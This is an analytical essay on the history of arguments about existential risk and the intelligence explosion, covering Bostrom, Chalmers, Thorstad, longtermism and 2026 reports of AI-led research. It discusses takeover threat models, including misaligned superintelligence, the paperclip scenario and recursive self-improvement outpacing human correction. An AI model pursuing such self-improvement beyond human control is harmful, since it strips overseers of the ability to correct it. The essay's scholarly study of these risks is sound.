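In 2013 Bostrom, by then the director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restated the case in the journal *Global Policy*. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The earlier classes depended on whether humanity becomes posthuman, while the new ones depend on whether it reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Extinction and stagnation prevent humanity from reaching this level. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches it but wastes most of its value, and in subsequent ruination, a good start is followed by ruin.

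The new wording sounds like economics, but much of the content is the same. Bostrom expected a mature civilisation to be able to settle space with self-copying probes, redesign human biology, copy brains onto computers and build superintelligent minds. These powers would have to be readily available, but the civilisation would not have to use them. He also wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. A society that chose to stay as it is would meet his requirement if it could later choose differently, which is a weaker demand than the one he made in 2002.

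"Humanity" now explicitly meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including machines. This seems to include the machine successors Hans Moravec welcomed. But Bostrom's first example of a flawed realisation was a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. So machines could replace people without catastrophe only if they also had what makes a future worth having.

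The case also came to draw on a wider range of ethical ideas. Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a shared project that people owe some loyalty. He also mentioned duties to pass on what earlier generations had built, and the likelihood that most people would support prevention after thinking about it. His most original addition was an argument from uncertainty about values, which did not depend on estimates of how many minds could exist in the future. If people do not yet know what the best future would be, they have reason to keep humanity alive and able to learn, so that later generations can choose better.

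Bostrom also made an estimate that left out space settlement and minds run on computers. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. When he included minds copied onto computers throughout the reachable universe, he estimated a potential 10⁵⁴ years of experience.

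The argument then entered effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bostrom gave a talk called *Astronomical stakes* at the movement's conference, EA Global, in 2015. Around 2017 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the term longtermism for the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition readers could accept without having heard of posthumans.

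According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, longtermists usually use the phrase for the value lost by never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom's 2003 title referred to the value lost by expanding late. Longtermists kept his argument for safety but made little use of the part about people alive today who might die too soon.

### Whose lives count, and how small a chance

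Bostrom's figures depend on the assumptions that an additional happy life is good in itself, that two such lives are twice as good as one, and that it makes no difference when they occur. Someone who cares about making people happy but is indifferent to creating more happy people rejects the first assumption. They can still oppose extinction because it would kill people, but they would not count the loss of the 10¹⁶ later lives.

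In 2003 Bostrom claimed that these assumptions could be relaxed, and that his conclusion would still hold if future lives were discounted somewhat. It does so only if the discount rate is tiny or the discounting eventually stops. At a constant 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. The value of a life a million years from now is divided by a number with more than 4,000 digits, so even 10⁵² lives would be worth practically nothing. But a constant discount would imply that one death today matters more than millions of deaths in two thousand years, which few philosophers accept.

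The other moral views in the 2013 paper add support for the claim that extinction would be very bad, but much less for the claim that preventing it should come before everything else. Loyalty to the human project, for example, does not become a billion times stronger when the estimate of future lives becomes a billion times larger. Bostrom acknowledged that the priority of existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories, so someone who takes these other views seriously has reason to spend a good deal on prevention, but not everything.

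Very large numbers cause another difficulty, even for someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives. A charity with a far-fetched plan could then claim priority over one that reliably saves children from malaria, and nobody could check a probability that small. Bostrom described the problem himself in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a philosopher's wallet by promising an enormous reward that the philosopher cannot quite rule out. In the 2013 paper, he mentioned very small chances only in a note, as an unresolved issue.

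Bostrom's 2013 estimate equates 10⁵⁴ years of experience with 10⁷¹ computer operations, but at his rate of 10¹⁷ operations per second, that many operations would provide only 10⁵⁴ seconds. The two figures differ by a factor of about thirty million. His conclusion is the same whichever is right, so evidence has little influence on the argument.

Defenders can reply that the case for reducing AI risk does not depend on such small probabilities. If a public programme could lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save an expected 80 million of the people now alive, without counting future generations. This is a good answer for governments, which can change the risk noticeably. An individual donor may change it by one part in a billion or less, but a single vote in a large election may have just as small a chance of changing the result, and many people think voting is worthwhile.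 Whether a donor should act on so small a probability depends on whether there is evidence for the estimate.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also wrote *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts Bostrom's values for the sake of argument but disputes his calculation. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that the more dangerous we think the world is, the less reason we have to expect a long future.

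Suppose that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, and that each century it survives is equally valuable. It can then expect to survive 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, a total of four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise the total to five, a gain of one century. With a risk of 1% per century, the total would rise from 99 to 100, the same gain. A higher risk makes it more important to remove this century's danger but also shortens the future that removing it would save. The two effects cancel exactly, so the gain stays at one century, which is valuable but far less than ten million years.

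In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth. To live them all, humanity must survive ten million centuries. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires the risk to average less than about two in a million per century. A reduction that Bostrom described as a millionth of a percentage point therefore requires almost complete safety for a billion years, though it sounds trivial.

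The main reply, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, is that the present is unusually dangerous and that risk will fall sharply afterwards. In 2013 Bostrom gave three reasons to expect low risk after technological maturity: a disaster on one planet would not destroy colonies on others, few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and superintelligent advisers would foresee dangers. Thorstad doubts that settling other planets or growing richer would lower the risk far enough and soon enough. Colonies would protect against an asteroid, for example, but not against a hostile superintelligence that could follow people there.

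The value of removing this century's existential risk depends heavily on how far the risk falls afterwards. If it is 20% this century and 1% in every later one, removing this century's risk gains an expected 20 centuries. If it later falls to one in a million per century, the expected gain is 200,000 centuries. Someone who gives that second possibility only a 10% chance should still expect to gain about 20,000 centuries, so uncertainty about how far the risk will fall is not enough to support Thorstad's conclusion. He has to show that a lasting fall to such low levels is very improbable.

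Other defenders point out that later centuries may be worth more than this one, because a civilisation that spreads will contain more people. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and value grows in proportion to time, removing this century's risk gains five times as much as it would if every century had equal value. The gain becomes astronomical only if growth stays very fast for a very long time.

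The argument therefore depends mostly on Bostrom's third reason. A superintelligence with good goals is the best candidate for cutting risk permanently within a century or so. In that respect, the longtermist case for reducing AI risk still depends on the transhumanist hope. Sceptics who expect no superintelligence can reject the astronomical numbers, but they also have less reason to fear AI. Someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to end humanity this century cannot easily deny that it could also make humanity much safer.

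### When to build superintelligence

In February 2026, Bostrom returned to people now alive, whom longtermists had set aside (Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only them. Like Max More, he replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, and he puts the current toll at 170,000 deaths a day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

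In Bostrom's simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%, so they would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of immediately killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

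This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk over time, and derives the best number of years to wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

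| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waits are longest when research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little when research is very slow and doesn't need to last long when research is very fast.

Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the real rate of about 0.75%, because he spreads deaths evenly over time, even though most people now alive will die decades from now. With the real rate and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the best wait is about 20 years instead of nine, or somewhat less because today's population will age. This weakens the case for a short wait but does not change the 97% threshold.

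Bostrom's more detailed models add a preference for earlier benefits, risk aversion and improvements in quality of life. He also assumes that safety research will speed up once the finished system exists, because researchers can test it and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on two untested assumptions: that the finished system will make safety research much faster, and that its owners will stop once they have it.

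His recommendation differs from the main one of 2003 because he counts different people. For someone who also counts future generations, the drawback of waiting is the chance that another disaster ends humanity first. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that Bostrom cited in 2013, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. If that figure replaces the rate of individual deaths, and the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years, by which time the risk is below 1%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

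*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is consistent with the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom told person-affecting utilitarians to value speed. In a preface to the online version of the 2026 paper, he explained that he had planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of future generations too, but had set this aside for later work that "might never get done". A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion defended the narrower view as one component of a fuller ethics, worth examining separately before combining it with others.

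Bostrom wrote that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. But he listed fourteen ways a pause could backfire, and wrote only a few sentences about the possible side benefits of calling for one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for rushing ahead and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The comparison with surgery is also imperfect because a patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, while a company that launches a superintelligence accepts it for eight billion people, including young and healthy ones who would rather wait. Bostrom discusses these conflicts of interest and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. His basic model cannot represent consent. In a note, he allows the risk to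 be read as the share of people who die, so the model would also justify killing 96% of humanity for certain if the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years.

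## The intelligence explosion as an argument with premises

Yudkowsky's claim that people will get only one attempt at superintelligence depends on machines improving themselves faster than anyone can correct them. This idea comes from a few sentences by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing to break German naval codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966; many scholars date the paper to 1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

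Good's original argument contained both a case for haste and a warning. He opened the paper by writing that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but he later attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote his passage on the intelligence explosion usually leave out both statements, though Gizmodo included them. In a 1959 lecture, Good had allowed that the result might be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

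Good's argument is short because it leaves several premises unstated. He assumed that people could build the first ultraintelligent machine, and that one scale of intelligence covers both people and machines. He also assumed that the machines would build successors if they could, and that thinking alone is enough for design, although a chip designer also needs factories, test results and money.

Good's most important assumption is that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

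### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, supplied many of the missing steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, developed a talk he had given at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who was unimpressed by the argument, complained on the IEET website that Chalmers would not define his main terms. The published paper defines all three:

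- AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises and a conclusion, each of which holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
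3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true.

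Chalmers expected human-level AI mainly because he thought the brain was a machine whose workings people would eventually be able to copy closely enough on a computer. The philosopher John Searle had argued that such a copy might behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers avoided this dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose thought the brain relied on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Chalmers answered that, if so, engineers could build machines that used the same processes.

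To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relied on an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. But if engineers reached human level by machine learning, they could improve the learning process or run it for longer. Companies have since taken this route. Chalmers thought that writing an AI's program directly was unlikely to work.

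The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 such steps are enough. The thesis therefore has to hold for only one kind of machine, over about 49 generations.

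Chalmers also showed how to make the argument without a general notion of intelligence. This version needs one ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and something people care about, such as science. The link can be indirect, since excellent programmers who were poor scientists might still write programs that were good at science.

He sorted the reasons an explosion might not happen into three classes: structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and obstacles that keep machines or people from using their abilities.

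| Class | What might go wrong | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No mind can be much more intelligent than a human | Evolution is unlikely to have stopped so close to a limit |
| Structural | Humans cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | They can probably copy brains and then improve the copies |
| Structural | Each improvement is smaller than the last | Small differences between designers can make large differences to their designs |
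| Correlation | Machines get better at programming but not at much else | They could probably build other systems with the missing abilities |
| Use of abilities | War, accidents or shortages stop the work | War and accidents could; energy should last for many generations |
| Use of abilities | People or machines decide not to build the next generation | This is the most likely way for the process to stop |

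Machines might decide against building successors because their designers had made them reluctant, or because they worked out that successors would not serve their interests. Governments might try to stop the research. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to stop it, because a foreign power might then build the machine first. Vinge had made a similar argument in 1993.

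### What Chalmers left out

Chalmers's argument for the Singularity does not rely on most of the support transhumanists had offered for it. Its only timeframe is "within centuries", whereas Yudkowsky had once predicted a singularity by 2021 and Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

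Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on Moore's law, because he thought the main difficulty was finding the right software. Faster computers could make an intelligence explosion quicker, but he treated increases in speed and intelligence as separate. The argument also does not require progress in rockets, medicine or any other technology outside AI. Nor does it assume a good outcome, and Chalmers listed the end of disease and the end of the human race among the possible results.

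This caution makes Chalmers's argument weaker. If AI+ arrived 30 years after AI, and AI++ another 30 years after that, all three premises would be true, but Yudkowsky's argument about a single attempt would not apply, because it requires a much faster process. Chalmers thought "within years" was also a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he did not use that reading in his official argument.

### The symposium of 2012

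The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012). The commentators included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. They were a much broader group than the one Hanson had assembled in 1998, though Hanson, Bostrom and the writer Damien Broderick belonged to both. By Chalmers's count, about four wholeheartedly expected a singularity, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholehearted sceptics. Only three of those seven discussed his premises in detail.

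Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that each improvement might be smaller than the last, so that the series would approach a limit. Chalmers correctly replied that he had defined each machine in the series as improving on its designer by at least a fixed amount, but this definition doesn't show that real machines will keep making improvements of that size. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) report that the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's article after a misunderstanding with the editors.

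The theory of computation divides machines into classes by what they could compute in principle. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, argued that a machine in one class can never create a machine in a higher one. Chalmers answered that if human minds belong to the class of ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to it. The class would then contain an enormous range of intelligence, and nothing suggests that humans are near the top of it.

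Chalmers had argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce human-level AI faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will be living on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence about the difficulty. Chalmers largely accepted this objection and treated evolution as only supporting evidence. Following Shulman and Bostrom, he added that octopuses are better evidence because they evolved their intelligence separately from humans.

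Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average scores on intelligence tests were already rising by three points a decade, and culture and the economy were making whole societies more capable, so humanity would eventually reach superintelligence without any self-improving machine. Chalmers replied that this ignored the timing. At three points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but nothing like the distance between a human and a mouse. This is a fair answer on test scores. It also shows that Chalmers's argument depends more on speed than the phrase "within decades" suggests, because without speed Hanson would be right that nothing unusual follows.

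Another commentary, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. If every mind and process in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants might notice nothing. Chalmers expected something in their world to remain slow enough for comparison, but he agreed that the boundary between faster and better thinking is hard to draw. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It might never have a thought beyond those scientists, but that would hardly matter to anyone dealing with it. Great speed and large numbers of copies could therefore have much of the effect of superintelligence even if the proportionality thesis were false.

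Chalmers found it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had concentrated on that thesis, since he suspected his argument depended on it. He thought one of the most interesting challenges came from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, so it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but few people would believe it, because pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. Teachers can't rebuild a pupil the way engineers can rebuild a machine, but a defender of the intelligence explosion still has to show that no other limit, such as the time experiments take, has the same effect.

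### The range of views in *Singularity Hypotheses*

In the same year, Eden, Moor and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of twenty chapters from the academic publisher Springer, with short replies after most of them. Four chapters argue that machines may become superintelligent, five discuss the dangers and what to do about them, four consider improved humans and copied brains, and six are sceptical. The remaining chapter is the editors' overview.

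Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel called an intelligence explosion probable and defined it as a level of intelligence 100 to 1,000 times that of humans. The transhumanist David Pearce instead expected a "biointelligence explosion", in which people redesign themselves but remain biological. Theodore Modis argued that the Singularity cannot happen because growth in nature levels off, and Vinge and Kurzweil answered him. Bringsjord and two colleagues described belief in the Singularity as a matter of faith. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman reported that a panel of the main American association of AI researchers had regretted a tendency to dwell on radical outcomes in the distant future.

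The range is wide partly because the contributors were discussing different hypotheses. Chalmers had dropped accelerating change from his argument, but the editors' overview presents it as the basis of a "powerful" argument for the Singularity and mentions forecasts of a transformation before the middle of the century. Modis's objection to growth curves answers that argument well. It does not apply to Chalmers's version, which relies on no historical curve, unless the improvement of AI would level off for the same reasons. Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, wrote the overview with three others.

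### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad took up a question on which Chalmers had found the discussion disappointing. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that machines could have general intelligence and come close to the human level, but denied that they would keep improving fast enough for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. He gave five reasons to doubt that such growth would last.

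He first argued that the burden of proof falls on those who claim that machines will leave humans as far behind as humans have left mice. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that it is possible is not enough.

He then argued that ideas get harder to find. Researchers find the easy ideas first, much as people fishing in a pond first catch the fish that are easiest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent so much more on it. Thorstad held that artificial researchers would meet the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas would be harder for any researcher to find.

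Bottlenecks were another reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical constraints were a further reason, because transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips overheat if they use too much power.

Finally, he argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

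Chalmers's only direct evidence for the proportionality thesis was that a small difference between Turing and an average human enabled Turing to design a computer, while the average human designs nothing important. Thorstad also objected that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both criticisms are right. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* goes too far when it says the thesis must be true at every point in time, because Chalmers needs it to hold for only a limited number of generations.

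The argument from chess is the weakest of Thorstad's five reasons because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one at any level. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had warned that a change of scale could make the proportionality thesis true or false, and his warning also applies to Thorstad's argument against him.

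Bottlenecks and physical limits are real, but their effect depends on when they set in. If AI research became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, ten years of research would still fit into one. This would fall well short of what Loosemore and Goertzel described but might leave regulators and safety researchers very little time.

*Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote with a co-author, builds its reply on this point. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that a short burst of dangerous progress is credible. Both replies concede a good deal to Thorstad. If the weak version is the one that matters, the argument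 never depended on the comparison with the mouse or on much of the transhumanist picture of what would follow.

### From the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to an equation

Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find is the most serious, and answering it requires numbers. The dispute behind it goes back to a 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought one small project might find the right design for an AI, which would then improve itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not catch up. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, spread across many firms that copied and traded with each other, so they would all speed up more or less together.

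Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose laboratory invented the mouse. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help them build better tools. They did, but the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was incomplete because the tools did not improve the brains of the people using them. His favourite example was the evolution of humans from ape-like ancestors, in which fairly modest changes to the brain led to science and cities. Hanson gave more of the credit to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned.

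Each could explain the other's examples, so the examples settled nothing. But they disagreed about a quantity. Yudkowsky later called it the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement a machine gets by putting its improved abilities back into research. Economists who study innovation already had an equation for something similar. If A is the level of software and R is the amount of research effort, then

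growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually less than one because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce about 1.5 times the progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same researchers make progress at only 71% of the old rate after software has doubled.

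Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good provides twice as much research effort on the same computers. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and growth is hyperbolic. With β at 0.7, each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

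| Improvement in software | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 1,000,000,000-fold (30 doublings) | 6.5 years | 15 years | 49 years |
| Without limit | 7.5 years | never | never |

People who disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense could still agree that software will improve a thousandfold within seven years of full automation. For someone worried about safety, the initial rate of improvement matters about as much as whether growth later accelerates.

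Under this equation, Thorstad's figures on chips are also weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over 43 years, but the power of chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling required only about 14% more research effort to keep progress steady. If each doubling had also doubled the number of effective researchers, chips would have improved faster and faster. This did not happen because chips could not do their own research. Ideas did get harder to find, as Thorstad said, but not nearly fast enough to cancel such a feedback loop.

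But chips also need factories, and improving AI software requires experiments on expensive computers. If a laboratory's millions of artificial researchers all have to wait for the same computers, adding more researchers achieves little, and λ falls.

A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a related doubt about the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to software quality. He thought a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer, whom Davidson's co-author had called Ava, would have all her blind spots. The co-author replied that people can retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring humans has a worse problem because it must accept weaker candidates as it grows. Even a modest shortfall in effort would matter. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, growth stops accelerating if research effort rises only as A^0.83, which means that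 doubling software quality multiplies effort by 1.8 instead of 2.

### Estimates and measurements in 2025 and 2026

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). For the ratio of λ to β, they used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. The central value matches the accelerating case above, but the range extends well to both sides of one, the threshold for acceleration. They thought there was about a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures combine data from narrow areas of software with their own judgement, so someone could accept the data and still reject the figures.

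AI companies have begun to report how much of their research their own systems do. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and no one outside the company has repeated them. The share of work AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. By Thorstad's reasoning about bottlenecks, if AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

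In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) added that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This is far from the full automation the equation assumes.

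There are few outside tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that judging what counts as a good result may be harder to automate than writing code. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, September 2026) reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, whose tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

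If the feedback loop were already strong, AI should be improving faster and faster. Epoch's index does not show this so far, since it has risen at a steady rate after speeding up in 2024. But companies did most of the work on the models it covers before AI led much of their research, so the index could not yet reflect the change that Anthropic reported for the summer of 2026.

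## The argument of Superintelligence

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether the result would be a disaster. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) argued that an existential catastrophe was a plausible default, meaning the result to expect unless people first learned how to give a superintelligent machine the right goals. A reader who wants humanity to survive can follow the argument without also wanting to live for a thousand years, copy their mind onto a computer or settle other galaxies.

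Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 account of Bostrom's Oxford institute, that *Superintelligence* began as the AI chapter of a larger project on catastrophic risks in general, and that the chapter grew into the book.

### Why Bostrom avoided the word "singularity"

The first chapter opens with economic growth, as many transhumanist arguments had. In early prehistory, it took about a million years for productive capacity to grow enough to support another million people. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Bostrom repeated Hanson's calculation that another jump in the growth rate, as large as the earlier ones, would make the economy double every two weeks. He wrote that he put little weight on any of this, because the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not depend on fitting curves.

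He also dropped the word "singularity". He thought people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. He called Vinge's essay seminal and did not say that Vinge had been wrong. He kept one idea from the tradition, the intelligence explosion.

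In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom still used the name "singularity hypothesis" for the possibility that machines might go from human level to superintelligence in days. *Superintelligence*, published eleven years later, discusses the same possibility as a fast takeoff.

### Three papers before the book

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) based his forecast mainly on hardware. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹⁴ by estimating how much computing it takes to replace the retina and scaling this up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, computers would pass Moravec's figure between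 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough to copy the brain's basic principles in software.

IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure by 2005, but Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability below 50%. Bostrom says little about danger in the paper. He calls it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would never harm people, and expects someone to build them either way. The people he thanked include Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, all regulars on the Extropian list.

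The 2003 paper made the designers' choice of goal the main issue. Bostrom replaced the park benches he had imagined on the mailing list with paperclips, and he now described how the mistake might happen. A well-meaning team gets the goal system wrong, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. But the paper is also full of transhumanist hopes. Bostrom expected superintelligence to end ageing, upload minds and revive cryonics patients, and he concluded that people should build it, with great care, "as soon as possible".

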